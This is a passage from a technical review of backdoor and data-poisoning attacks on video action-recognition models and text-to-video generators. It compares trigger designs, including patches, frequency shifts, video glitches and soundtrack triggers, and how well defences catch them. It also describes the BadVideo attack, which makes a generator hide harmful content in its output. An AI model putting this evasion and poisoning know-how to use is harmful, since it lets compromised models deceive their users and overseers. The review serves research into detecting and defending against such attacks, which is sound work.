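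The test also favoured the defender, because it removed exactly as many videos as were poisoned. The original method of Tran and colleagues removes 1.5 times the expected maximum number of poisoned examples from every class. With a maximum of 30, it would remove 45 videos per class, or nearly half of the UCF-101 training set. A lower maximum would remove fewer videos but could leave poison behind. Spectral signatures can expose this attack, but using them without knowing the target class removes a large share of the training data when classes are so small.

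### What the attacker must know

This is a data-poisoning attack, but the attacker needs the training data and the design of the victim's network to build the clean model. The data must include videos from the other classes, even though the attacker alters only videos in the target class. The attacker does not need to know anything else about the victim's training.

These requirements are easy to meet if the victim downloads a public dataset and a well-known network such as I3D. Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker who supplies the entire dataset has all the data, but one who contributes a few files to a collection from many sources usually does not. Li, Wang and colleagues call it impractical to assume that the attacker can see the clean training set.

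Later image attacks, such as Narcissus and Checkerboard, need less information. Yang and colleagues compared 11 clean-label image attacks and found that only two, SIG and their own, involve no model training or optimisation by the attacker.

Attackers can also use optimised triggers without knowing the victim's network. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) did this with correctly labelled images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Adding an optimised trigger to target-class images did not reliably give high success rates on its own. The attack also needed gradient alignment, which alters the poisoned images so that training on them changes the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants.

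## Ordinary image triggers, video glitches and sound

Hammoud and colleagues showed that five ordinary triggers from image research also work on videos if the attacker can change the labels, so such an attacker doesn't need the optimised patch that Zhao and colleagues designed. Hammoud and colleagues also tried triggers that look like technical faults and triggers in the soundtrack.

The paper assumes a supply-chain attacker, a company that trains a model for a customer. The customer accepts the model only if it performs well on private test videos. The company poisons 10% of the training set, then trains the model as usual. On UCF-101, that means relabelling about 950 videos, which makes the target class more than ten times as large as any other. Counting the videos in each class would reveal the imbalance, but the customer never sees the training set.

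### Static and dynamic triggers

A static trigger is the same in every frame, while a dynamic trigger changes from frame to frame. A dynamic patch, for example, changes position. Dynamic SIG varies the frequency of the stripes, dynamic WaNet warps each frame differently, and dynamic FTrojan strengthens different wave patterns in different frames. For the blending attack, Hammoud and colleagues blended a faint picture into the frames in the static version and fresh random noise into each frame in the dynamic one.

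The table gives attack success rates on I3D.

| Trigger | UCF-101, static | UCF-101, dynamic | HMDB-51, static | HMDB-51, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.63% | 99.97% | 98.89% | 99.54% |
| Blending | 99.26% | 99.44% | 86.73% | 95.95% |
| SIG | 99.97% | 100% | 99.80% | 100% |
| WaNet | 99.84% | 99.79% | 99.61% | 99.80% |
| FTrojan | 99.34% | 99.34% | 97.52% | 98.69% |

Clean accuracy on UCF-101 was between 93.95% and 94.29%, compared with 93.95% for a model without a backdoor. On HMDB-51, clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. On Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of videos of actions that people can recognise by ear, every success rate was above 95%.

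Only the blended picture on HMDB-51 gave a weak result. HMDB-51 has fewer than 4,000 training videos, so the network was trained on fewer poisoned examples than on UCF-101. The dynamic version did better, but it also replaced the picture with noise, which may explain the improvement better than the change from frame to frame does.

In Hammoud and colleagues' comparisons across five triggers and three datasets, dynamic triggers raised the success rate in 11 of 15 cases but clean accuracy in only five. These figures support their claim that dynamic triggers almost always improve the success rate, but not their claim that the same is true of clean accuracy.

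The attack also works on networks other than I3D. The team tested the patch, SIG and FTrojan on SlowFast and on TSM, a network that uses two-dimensional image filters and exchanges information between neighbouring frames. Success rates ranged from 97.78% to 100%.

### Why image triggers failed in the earlier experiments

These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that image attacks are far less effective on video, although Hammoud and colleagues present the two as contradictory. Zhao's team tested visible patches on correctly labelled videos, which a network can classify without learning the patch.

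Hammoud's team also used far more poisoned data, and neither team varied the labels and the amount of poison separately, so the experiments don't show how much each contributed. Li, Wang and colleagues relabelled their poisoned videos too, but used a different and much fainter trigger. When they poisoned only 1% of the training set, three of their four networks hardly learned the backdoor, so wrong labels may not be enough when only a few dozen videos are poisoned.

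### How many frames need the trigger

In the main experiments, the team added the trigger to all 32 frames of the clip that the network receives, so sampling and cropping could not remove it. An attacker who trained the model knows its settings and could get the same result by submitting a video of exactly 32 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels. A system can prevent this by requiring longer or larger videos.

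Sampling determines how much of the trigger the network receives. Suppose the trigger is in every tenth frame of a long video and the model takes every second frame. A clip that starts on a triggered frame, or an even number of frames away from one, contains six or seven triggered frames, while a clip that starts one frame later contains none. Cropping can remove a corner patch from every frame, but blending, SIG, WaNet and FTrojan alter the whole picture, so part of the trigger always remains.

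Hammoud and colleagues measured the effect of triggering fewer frames. For each model, they used the same number of triggered frames per clip in training and testing. These are the success rates for static triggers on UCF-101.

| Trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.62% | 99.58% | 99.68% | 99.63% |
| Blending | 65.15% | 96.25% | 98.57% | 99.26% |
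| SIG | 95.27% | 99.58% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| WaNet | 69.84% | 94.90% | 98.36% | 99.84% |
| FTrojan | 3.52% | 3.75% | 95.00% | 99.34% |

A patch in a single frame nearly always works, but FTrojan fails completely with eight frames and succeeds with 16. On Kinetics-Sounds, its success rate was still only 5.95% with 16 frames.

A second experiment varied the number of triggered frames separately in training and testing. Models trained with one triggered frame per clip had the best success rates across the test conditions. A model trained only on clips with 32 triggered frames can come to depend on the repetition, and may then miss a trigger that appears once. Training on one triggered frame forces the model to respond to that frame alone, and extra ones do no harm. The team therefore concludes that an attacker should train for the worst case, in which sampling leaves only one triggered frame.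 This advice may not suit every trigger, since models could hardly learn FTrojan from single frames.

The result means that a trigger does not have to run through the whole video, so a reviewer who looks at only a few frames could easily miss it.

Most video files also use lossy compression, which discards fine detail to save space. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that stronger compression makes it much harder to plant a backdoor with an invisible trigger. Hammoud's success rates for the faint triggers might therefore be lower if the attacker had to save and upload the altered videos.

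### Lag, compression glitches and blur

Hammoud and colleagues used frame lag, compression glitches and motion blur as triggers, all of which are common in real videos. The lag was two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets, while the glitch and the blur each affected five frames of the clip. All three attacks poisoned 10% of the videos in the whole set and relabelled them.

| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
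|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.20% | 98.76% | 98.19% |
| Compression glitch | 99.87% | 99.22% | 98.51% |
| Motion blur | 99.92% | 97.52% | 99.22% |

Of the three triggers, only frame lag lowered clean accuracy on UCF-101, by one percentage point. All three also worked on SlowFast and TSM, with success rates of at least 97.96%.

The attacker benefits because a person who notices the fault has an innocent explanation for it. The team says these videos look completely natural but reports no test with human viewers. The labels are still wrong, so the disguise helps mainly when the attacker submits a video to the trained model.

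### Results of the standard defences

Hammoud and colleagues tested three image defences on their backdoored video models. Activation clustering found 34% of the UCF-101 videos with a patch, SIG or FTrojan, and none of those with lag or blur. It also wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of the clean videos. If these rates held for the whole training set, a defender would remove about 1,200 clean videos along with about 320 of the 950 poisoned ones.

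STRIP could detect the patch and FTrojan, but videos with the three natural triggers had entropy scores close to those of clean videos. Pruning failed against every trigger tested. On Kinetics-Sounds, clean accuracy fell to chance while the attack success rate remained very high.

Li, Wang and colleagues repeated some of these tests with static versions of the five image triggers, using SlowFast instead of I3D and poisoning 20% of each class. In the table, the middle columns give attack success rates, and the last column gives the share of triggered videos that STRIP caught when set to flag 15% of clean ones. Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to imitate the copy's internal features. Trigger unlearning reconstructs a possible trigger, adds it to correctly labelled videos and trains the model on them.

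| Trigger | No defence | Pruning | Distillation | Trigger unlearning | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.6% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 49.3% | 93.5% |
| Blending | 99.4% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 96.8% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 22.9% | 98.8% |
| WaNet | 95.3% | 89.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| FTrojan | 83.4% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 24.9% |

STRIP caught nearly all the videos with the three more visible triggers, and distillation removed the two fainter ones with little loss of clean accuracy. Together, the two defenses would have worked well against all five triggers. Neither team tried distillation on the natural triggers.

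Hammoud's team found that STRIP could detect FTrojan and pruning could not remove it, while Li's team found the opposite. The teams used different networks, datasets and poisoning rates, and the backdoor was weaker in Li's experiments to begin with, so these results are weak evidence about FTrojan in general.

Activation clustering did even worse in Li's tests, finding none of the videos poisoned with a patch, blending or FTrojan. The large number of poisoned videos may explain this, because the method treats the smaller of two clusters as suspicious. When an attacker relabels 20% of the videos in all the other classes, the target class contains about 20 poisoned videos for each clean one, so the smaller cluster is more likely to consist of clean videos.

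### The cost of trigger inversion on video

Hammoud and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse or similar defences, because they considered them too expensive for video. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has

$$224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$$

values, and a search for a trigger has to choose each of them. A clip of 32 frames has

$$32 \times 150{,}528 = 4{,}816{,}896$$

Each step of the search also runs the video network forwards and backwards over whole clips, and the defender must repeat the search for each of the 101 classes in UCF-101. With nearly five million values to adjust, the search may find a small change that makes even a clean model predict the target class, so the result can be less informative.

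Running Neural Cleanse on a video model takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Zhao and colleagues did so, though it missed their optimised patch. Li, Wang and colleagues ran it on ten of the 101 classes, including the real target class, and it detected all five image triggers. The anomaly index was 3.4 for FTrojan and between 134.1 and 269.2 for the others, against a detection threshold of 2. A real defender would not know which ten classes to choose and would have to search all 101, which would take about ten times as much computation.

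These indices are much larger than those from image research partly because Li's team compared the reciprocals of the trigger sizes. Suppose the median trigger size is 100, the median absolute deviation is 10, and the target class's trigger size is 10. The original formula gives an index of $90/14.8$, or about 6. With reciprocals, the target class's value is 0.1, the median is 0.01, and the deviation is about 0.001, so the index is about 90.

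A defender who expects a static trigger could reduce the work by searching for a single image and adding it to all 32 frames. This brings the number of unknowns back to 150,528, though each step still requires running the video network. The shortcut would not suit a trigger that changes from frame to frame. It would also fail against frame lag, because adding a fixed pattern to the pixels cannot reproduce a change in the order or timing of the frames.

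### Triggers in the soundtrack

Some video classifiers also use sound. They convert it into a spectrogram, a picture that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and process it with an image network. Earlier attacks on sound used frequencies that people cannot hear, but Hammoud and colleagues point out that spectrograms usually leave those out. They chose two quiet triggers within the audible range, a steady tone at 800 hertz and noise between 5,000 and 6,000 hertz.

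On Kinetics-Sounds, the tone succeeded 96.36% of the time and the noise 95.96%. Clean accuracy fell from 49.21% to 47.21% with the tone and 47.61% with the noise. The team describes the triggers as inaudible but reports no listening test. It also suggests using everyday sounds such as breathing, clapping or birdsong as triggers but did not test them.

The team then combined the video and sound networks in two ways. In early fusion, a new classifier makes one decision using the features from both networks. In late fusion, each network scores the classes separately, and the system combines the scores. The table gives the range of attack success rates over the eight video triggers and two sound triggers.

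| Where the trigger is | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 98.19–99.81% | 63.41–75.06% |
| Sound only | 92.23–93.72% | 70.98–77.91% |
| Both | 99.81–100% | 99.29–100% |

With late fusion, a clean network can sometimes override a backdoored one, as the optical-flow network did in some of Zhao's tests. Hammoud and colleagues therefore suggest that a customer could outsource the training of the more expensive network, train the other in-house, and use late fusion as a defence.

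This is weak protection on its own, since the attack still succeeds on about two thirds of the videos or more. It also lowers accuracy. With a backdoor only in the video network, clean accuracy was 77% to 80% with late fusion and 86% to 88% with early fusion. The clean video network was far more accurate than the clean sound network, but it corrected no more of the errors made by the backdoored network it was paired with. The size of the backdoored network's scores may matter more than the clean network's accuracy. If so, limiting how far one network can outweigh the other might improve the defence.

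Late fusion also held up better in research on adversarial examples. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) reports that adversarial noise lowered mean average precision (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) from 0.41 to 0.07 with early fusion and from 0.44 to 0.27 with late fusion.

Poisoning both video and sound always increased the success rate in Hammoud's experiments, but it can also make an attack weaker than poisoning only one. Han, Wu and colleagues found this in *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, which studied systems that recognise speech from a speaker's voice and lip movements. Video contributed more to the backdoor even though the systems relied more on sound to recognise speech, so a defender can't assume that an attacker will choose the input a system relies on most. By selecting which examples to poison, and whether to poison the video, the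 sound or both, the researchers achieved a success rate above 93% with 23 of 45,839 training examples poisoned.

### Could an ordinary glitch activate the backdoor?

People could discover a backdoor by accident if common faults trigger it. For example, if a bad connection made videos stutter and the model labelled all of them "applying eye make-up", the first class in UCF-101, someone would probably investigate.

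Hammoud and colleagues did not test whether accidental video faults activate the backdoor. Their models' accuracy on clean videos is indirect evidence that this rarely happens. UCF-101 consists of YouTube videos, some of which presumably contain real blur and compression errors. Accuracy would have fallen if these had often activated the backdoor, but it didn't fall for either trigger. The clean training videos contain the same kinds of faults with correct labels, which may teach the network to respond only to the attacker's version. This evidence doesn't cover systems whose cameras or connections produce many more faults than the test videos contain.

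Experiments with physical triggers show how much such training examples matter. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face recognisers with a bandana as the trigger. Of 26 other accessories, including hats and headbands, more than half activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. With sunglasses as the trigger, only one of 15 other pairs activated the backdoor, apparently because three people in the clean training data wore glasses. When the researchers retrained the models without those three people, all 15 pairs activated it every time. For the bandana models, adding correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activations but did not eliminate them.

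Using image compression as a trigger poses the same problem. Duan, Hua and colleagues, in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, trained image classifiers to misclassify any JPEG-compressed image. Their supply-chain attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time across quality settings from 10 to 90. They acknowledge that ordinary users would activate this backdoor by saving a file, and propose a version that also requires a secret trigger. Other processing, such as JPEG2000 compression or random noise, did not activate their backdoor. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, also used compression as a trigger but only poisoned the training data. Their backdoor responded to related compression methods as well.

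The attacker has to trade reliability against secrecy. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that the more variation a trigger tolerates, the more inputs can activate the backdoor. If a lag trigger still works after re-encoding and resampling, a real lag is therefore also more likely to activate the backdoor.

Triggers that resemble common video faults are easy to test for because there are few such faults, whereas a secret patch could be almost anything. A customer could take videos that the model classifies correctly, add lag, blur and compression errors of various strengths, and check whether the wrong answers are concentrated in one class. A backdoor would send most of the videos to the same class, whereas ordinary faults should produce a variety of wrong answers.

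## A trigger spread across time

If an attacker copies an image trigger into every frame of a video, a defender can look for it one frame at a time. Li and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for this in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*. Their trigger changes each frame only slightly and forms a pattern over the whole clip. They expected defences borrowed from image research to miss it.

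Li and colleagues are a little unfair to the earlier work when they write that other teams put identical triggers into every frame. The optimised patch of Zhao and colleagues changes from frame to frame, as do the dynamic triggers of Hammoud and colleagues, and the brightness flicker from 2019 exists only as a change over time. Li and colleagues add a faint pattern that varies across both the picture and time, aimed at classifiers with many classes.

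### Shifting the frequencies of a clip

FTrojan hides its trigger in the wave patterns that make up a single image. Li and colleagues do the same with a clip, treating time as a third direction alongside height and width. The attacker works in three steps:

1. Write the video as a weighted sum of basis videos $b_n$, which are simple patterns that vary over time as well as across the picture. The weights are $r_n$.
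2. Add the same amount $\delta$ to the weights in a chosen set $I$.
3. Add the basis videos up again with the new weights to get an ordinary video.

In one formula, the poisoned video is

$$\tilde{v} = \Pi\left(\sum_{n} \left(r_n + \delta\,\mathbf{1}_{n \in I}\right) b_n\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{n \in I}$ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others, and $\Pi$ turns every pixel value back into a whole number from 0 to 255. The sum equals the original video plus $\delta \sum_{n \in I} b_n$, which doesn't depend on the video. Apart from the final corrections, every poisoned video therefore receives the same moving pattern.

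An example with a single cosine wave shows how such a pattern can be tiny in each frame and still add up. Over eight frames, let one pixel change by +2, 0, −2, 0, +2, 0, −2, 0. No frame differs from the original by more than 2 of 255 levels, and the pixel's average stays the same. To look for this rhythm, a program can multiply each change by the matching value of the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and add up the results:

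$$2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 8$$

If every pixel of a 224 by 224 frame follows the same rhythm, the total is $8 \times 50{,}176 = 401{,}408$. A still background contributes nothing, because a pixel that stays at 100 gives 100 − 100 + 100 − 100 = 0. Moving objects contribute positive and negative amounts that partly cancel. A network whose filters cover several frames can learn to compute something like this sum.

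In the main experiments, the team applied a Fourier transform to clips of 32 frames and shifted 6,250 of the resulting weights, combining ten frequencies in time with 25 random frequencies in each direction of the picture. They shifted each weight by 50,000. The usual way of converting back to pixels divides by the number of values in the clip, about 1.6 million per colour, so one shifted weight changes a pixel by at most about 0.03 levels.

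The paper numbers the ten time frequencies 35 to 44, although a standard transform of 32 frames has only the frequencies 0 to 31. Its printed formula also omits the usual factor of $2\pi$, so frequency 35, taken literally, is about 5.6 cycles per clip. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to guess which scale the team used.

To measure visibility, the team calculated PSNR and SSIM separately for windows of 28 by 28 pixels and reported the worst window, so that a patch would not score well just because most of the picture is untouched. The new trigger had a PSNR of 41.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about two levels, and an SSIM of 0.972. The patch had 36.3 and 0.173, and WaNet had 34.3 and 0.842. FTrojan was fainter than the new trigger, with 47.4 and 0.982. Neither metric measures flicker, and the team reports no test with human viewers.

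### Results on four networks

In this dirty-label attack, the attacker can add videos to the training set and knows the list of classes but not the victim's network. The team altered 20% of the training videos and relabelled them as the first class. They used UCF-101, HMDB-51 and 50 classes from a collection of Greek sign-language videos. Two of the networks, R(2+1)D and S3D, split each three-dimensional filter into one step for space and one for time.

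| Network | Success, UCF-101 | Success, HMDB-51 | Success, sign language | Fall in clean accuracy (points, same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 3.5, 0.8, 5.7 |
| R(2+1)D | 99.4% | 99.6% | 100% | 7.5, 0.6, 4.5 |
| S3D | 96.9% | 90.4% | 100% | 0.3, 1.8, 1.6 |
| I3D | 97.3% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 1.5, 7.6, 2.0 |

Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in three of the twelve cases. The team argues that users would hardly notice the drop, especially compared with the drop from image attacks such as BadNets. In the team's own tests on SlowFast and UCF-101, however, the new trigger lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and a BadNets patch lowered it by only 1.0.

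The attack used many poisoned videos, about 1,900, or 20% of the UCF-101 training set. With 5% poisoned, the success rate was still above 90% on SlowFast and R(2+1)D. With 1%, it was about 80% on R(2+1)D, while the other three networks hardly learned the backdoor. Even 1% is 95 videos, enough to double the size of the target class. The results may vary between training runs, since a second experiment at 5%, with apparently identical settings, gave about 80% on SlowFast and R(2+1)D.

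R(2+1)D learned the backdoor before the normal task, so anti-backdoor learning, a defence that sets aside the examples a network learns fastest, might work here. The team did not test it.

The networks generally learned the trigger more easily when it used lower frequencies, larger shifts, or more shifted weights. S3D was the hardest to backdoor with few weights. When 5% of the videos were poisoned, it needed 7,225 shifted weights per time frequency, or 14% of the total, while SlowFast and R(2+1)D reached about 80% with 625.

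The attack does not depend on the Fourier transform. With a cosine or wavelet transform, success rates on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 ranged from 96.5% to 99.9%, although R(2+1)D lost about ten points of clean accuracy on HMDB-51. A transform made of random numbers had a 90.5% success rate on SlowFast. With the Fourier trigger, the attack also succeeded 97.8% of the time on TimeSformer, a video transformer.

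The wavelet results raise doubt about how much a trigger's spread over time matters. Each wavelet pattern covers two neighbouring frames by the paper's definition, and the patterns the team shifted touch only ten of the 32 frames. The wavelet trigger still succeeded more often than the Fourier trigger in five of the eight comparisons and was at most 0.4 percentage points behind in the other three. A network can therefore learn a trigger that doesn't run through the whole clip, though the team did not test whether the wavelet trigger evades defences.

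Sampling could still disrupt a trigger that depends on a pattern across frames. In the cosine example, a model that takes every other frame receives +2, −2, +2, −2 if it starts with the first frame, and no change if it starts with the second. A trigger made of many frequencies is less likely to disappear. When the team added theirs to 32-frame clips and kept 16 of the frames, the attack on S3D still succeeded 96.4% of the time, and the model's clean accuracy was 91.0%.

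### Comparison with triggers in single frames

Li and colleagues tested defences on SlowFast models trained on UCF-101. Three of the defences were forms of trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR. PT-RED measures a candidate trigger by how much it changes the pixel values rather than by how many pixels it changes. TABOR adds penalties to the Neural Cleanse search to discourage scattered or oversized patterns. The table gives the anomaly index of the target class, and an index above 2 counts as a detection.

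| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across time | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Patch | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blending | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| SIG | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| WaNet | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| FTrojan | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

An index of 0.1 means that the target class needed a change about as large as a typical class did, so Neural Cleanse did not flag it. The team attributes this to the trigger covering the whole video, but blending, SIG and WaNet also alter the whole picture in every frame, and all three detection methods caught them. FTrojan, the only other trigger that is as hard to see, also had low scores, so faintness may matter as much as timing. Testing a wave pattern of the same strength that stays constant over time would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include this comparison.

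In the version published in 2024, Li and colleagues write that existing methods detect all the attacks except their own. But TABOR missed FTrojan, giving it a score of 1.9, just below the threshold. The claim is true only if it means that at least one of the three methods detected each of the other attacks.

Some of PT-RED's detections are also less certain than they look. Its index, as the paper describes it, leaves out the constant 1.4826 that Neural Cleanse uses. Including the constant would lower PT-RED's scores for SIG and FTrojan to about 1.6 and 1.8, and it would have missed both. The median and the typical deviation are also calculated from few values, because only ten classes were searched.

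At a false-alarm rate of 15%, STRIP caught 25.7% of the videos with the new trigger, about the same share as for WaNet and FTrojan. Spreading the trigger across time therefore gave the attacker no advantage over those two triggers against STRIP. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned videos, but it also found none of the poisoned samples for three of the image triggers.

Attention distillation provides better evidence that the new trigger is harder to remove than other faint ones. This defense fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's maps of where each chosen layer responds most strongly. Each map adds up the squared outputs of all the layer's neurons at each position. The defense almost removed the WaNet and FTrojan backdoors, but lowered the new trigger's success rate only from 97.9% to 86.1%. Clean accuracy fell from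 81.0% to 75.4%.

After pruning, the attack still succeeded 86.8% of the time. But the team deleted only 10% of the neurons in one layer, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The original pruning method continues until accuracy starts to drop, so a defender could have pruned further. Trigger unlearning changed neither the attack's success rate nor the clean accuracy, perhaps because the search had not found a usable trigger to unlearn.

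The test of decoupled training is weak evidence of how well the original defence works. In the original, the defender first trains most of the network without labels, so that it can't link the trigger to the target class. They then train the final layers with labels, and finally fine-tune the whole network, trusting only the labels that look credible. To save computation, Li and colleagues trained the network to recognise how far a video had been rotated, then trained the final layers on the poisoned labels, and left out the last stage. Clean accuracy dropped to 41.9%, and the attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. Accuracy was below 50% for all six triggers, which is too low for the models to be useful.

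The team did not run I-BAU or Unicorn because of the computation required. They say a search in the frequency domain would also take too much computation because the range of possible frequencies "extends infinitely". But a digital clip has a finite number of frequency components, exactly as many as it has pixel values, and the trigger uses only about 0.4% of them. A defender could therefore modify Neural Cleanse to look for a change to a few frequencies instead of a few pixels. Each step would still require running the video network, but the trigger would be small when measured by the number of frequencies it changes.

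### Collateral damage

The backdoor was less precise than its designers intended. Li and colleagues trained four models with the trigger at time frequencies 35 to 44, then shifted other time frequencies in the test videos. Lower frequencies also activated the backdoor in every network. At higher frequencies the success rate fell, quickly for SlowFast above 50, but it stayed high for R(2+1)D. The team calls this activation at other frequencies collateral damage. When they used a cosine transform on SlowFast, the effect appeared mainly at middle frequencies.

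They suspect that the final corrections to the pixel values are responsible. A pixel that is already at 255 can't become brighter, so the changes in the cosine example would be 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0. This lowers the pixel's average by half a level and introduces frequencies that the attacker did not choose. If these side effects appear in many poisoned videos, the network may learn to associate them with the target class too.

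A simpler explanation is that the backdoor depends only partly on how the trigger changes over time. The tests changed the trigger's temporal frequencies but kept the attacker's spatial frequencies, so a network that had learned mainly the spatial pattern would behave the same way. This explanation would contradict the paper's claim that only a combination of faint patterns in consecutive frames can activate the backdoor. Shuffling the frames of a triggered video, or showing the model one triggered frame 32 times, would help settle the question, but the paper reports neither test.

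Collateral damage could help a defender, because an approximate copy of the trigger may be enough to expose the backdoor. As with lag and blur, the defender could add faint low-frequency waves to clean videos and check whether the wrong answers fall mostly in one class. They should also run this test on a model known to be clean, since even a model without a backdoor may favor some classes when videos are distorted.

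The obstacle is the spatial part of the trigger. The attacker draws 25 frequencies in each direction at random, and the experiments don't show whether a different selection would also activate the backdoor. If it would, a few trials might be enough, but otherwise there are far too many combinations to try, and the defender would need an optimisation method, like the frequency version of Neural Cleanse.

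Li and colleagues suspect that collateral damage makes their attack easier to detect, but they leave the question open. They compare the attack to WaNet, which Neural Cleanse could detect until WaNet's designers added noise mode. An attacker could copy that remedy by adding waves of neighbouring frequencies to some videos and leaving their labels correct, but this would alter even more of the training set.

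### Defences that use the whole clip

A defender who ignores time can miss a trigger, as research on event cameras shows. Instead of recording frames, these cameras record an event whenever a pixel's brightness rises or falls. A spiking network, whose neurons accumulate input and fire when they reach a threshold, then processes the events in order. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) made a clean-label trigger for such networks by changing only the times of the events. One version squeezes a whole recording into one of 16 time steps. The number of events at each pixel stays the same, so a defender who adds them up over time gets an identical picture with and without the trigger.

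Altering 59 recordings, less than 0.1% of a dataset of handwritten digits, was enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored convolutional networks scores of at most 0.47 when it searched only for patterns that stay constant over time. When Riaño and colleagues let the search vary the strength of each time step, it recovered a short burst, much like the real trigger, from every model. They did not compare the bursts for different classes, so a defender can't yet use this version to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

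Their most successful detector measures the share of events in each time step and compares it with clean recordings, without using the model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 100% of the recordings for two of the three triggers they tested and 93% to 94% for the third. They chose its measurements with these triggers in mind and warn that an attacker who leaves those measurements unchanged might escape detection.

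The trigger of Li and colleagues might already do so, because its waves brighten some parts of a frame and darken others, so the total brightness of each frame barely changes. A better starting point for ordinary video might be the frequency detector that Zeng, Park and colleagues built for images, extended to cover time and trained on clips with random faint waves. That detector could still miss a trigger whose frequencies are common in real movement.

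*USAD* (2026) compares whole sets of frames, on the reasoning that small changes add up over many frames. It took 40 frames from each attacked UCF-101 video and tested statistically whether they differed from clean frames of the same class. It detected 81.5% of the attacked videos with no false alarms. The attacks were adversarial examples rather than backdoor triggers, and the test covered only 65 videos from two classes. The method also ignores the order of the frames, so it can't recognise a rhythm across them.

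Giving many frames to a large model that understands both pictures and text doesn't solve the problem either. In tests on generated videos, *BadVideo* (2025) found that such models were still poor at detecting harmful content spread over time, and that the computation required rose quickly with the number of frames.

Other defences, such as *MM-BD* (2022), make no assumption about the type of trigger. *MM-BD* looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusually large margin, and it needs no clean data for detection. Li and colleagues did not test it.

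Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, observe that a backdoored model's loss rises more steeply than a clean model's when the weights change slightly. Like FT-SAM, their method trains the model further on a small clean dataset to reach a flatter region, but it also discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean inputs. They tested it on images and on video classification with UCF-101. Because the method never reconstructs a trigger, it doesn't have to search through millions of pixel values or guess the attacker's frequencies.

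## Backdoors in models that generate or segment video

Li and colleagues spread a trigger over the frames of an input video. An attacker who tampers with a text-to-video model can instead spread harmful content over the frames of the output. *BadVideo*, from 2025, appears to be the first backdoor attack on such a model. The trigger is text in the prompt, and the attacker's content appears in the video alongside the scene the prompt describes. The usual form of Neural Cleanse can't search for this backdoor because it compares a classifier's classes, and a video generator has none.

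### Details that the prompt leaves open

Text-to-video models often have billions of weights, and few users can afford to adapt one to their own needs. *BadVideo* describes a supply-chain attack in which a user downloads a pre-trained model and pays an outside company, the attacker, to fine-tune it on a small set of captioned videos. The user checks the quality of the finished model's videos and then puts the model into service.

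The model works much like the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it removes noise from all the frames together, guided by the prompt. To learn this, the network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a compressed video $z_t$ to which the training program has added noise $\epsilon$, and it predicts that noise. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

where $c$ is the encoded caption and $t$ indicates how much noise there is. The loss doesn't depend on whether the caption mentions everything in the video. If captions with the trigger always come with videos that contain something extra, the network learns to add it whenever the trigger appears. The attacker can therefore use the ordinary training program, and someone who only supplied a large share of the fine-tuning data might be able to do the same.

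A prompt for a video of a woman talking to the camera doesn't specify the wall behind her, or whether the light changes while she speaks. The generator has to fill in such details, and the attacker uses them in three ways:

- Parts of a message appear in different frames. Each part is harmless by itself, but a viewer puts them together.
- An object in the background, which the prompt didn't mention, gradually turns into something else, and the change conveys the message.
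- The style or mood of the scene changes, for example from a natural landscape to a polluted wasteland.

An unsuspecting user would activate the backdoor only if their prompt contained the trigger, perhaps because they had copied the prompt from someone else. Otherwise, the attacker has to submit prompts to the service that runs the model.

### Results on LaVie and Open-Sora

The team attacked LaVie, which has 3 billion weights and generates 16-frame videos, and Open-Sora 1.2, which has 1.1 billion weights and can generate videos up to 16 seconds long. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 captioned videos, 200 of them poisoned, and then generated videos from new captions with the trigger added. Volunteers watched 100 of these videos and judged whether they contained the hidden content. The team used a multimodal language model to check whether each video still showed what its prompt described.

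The last column of the table gives the Fréchet video distance (FVD) for prompts without the trigger. FVD compares the features of generated videos with those of real ones, and lower is better.

| Model | Hidden content | Attack success, judged by people | Videos that kept the prompt's content | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 78.5% | 327 |
| LaVie | Message in parts | 92.3% | 74.2% | 353 |
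| LaVie | Changing object | 91.6% | 72.8% | 342 |
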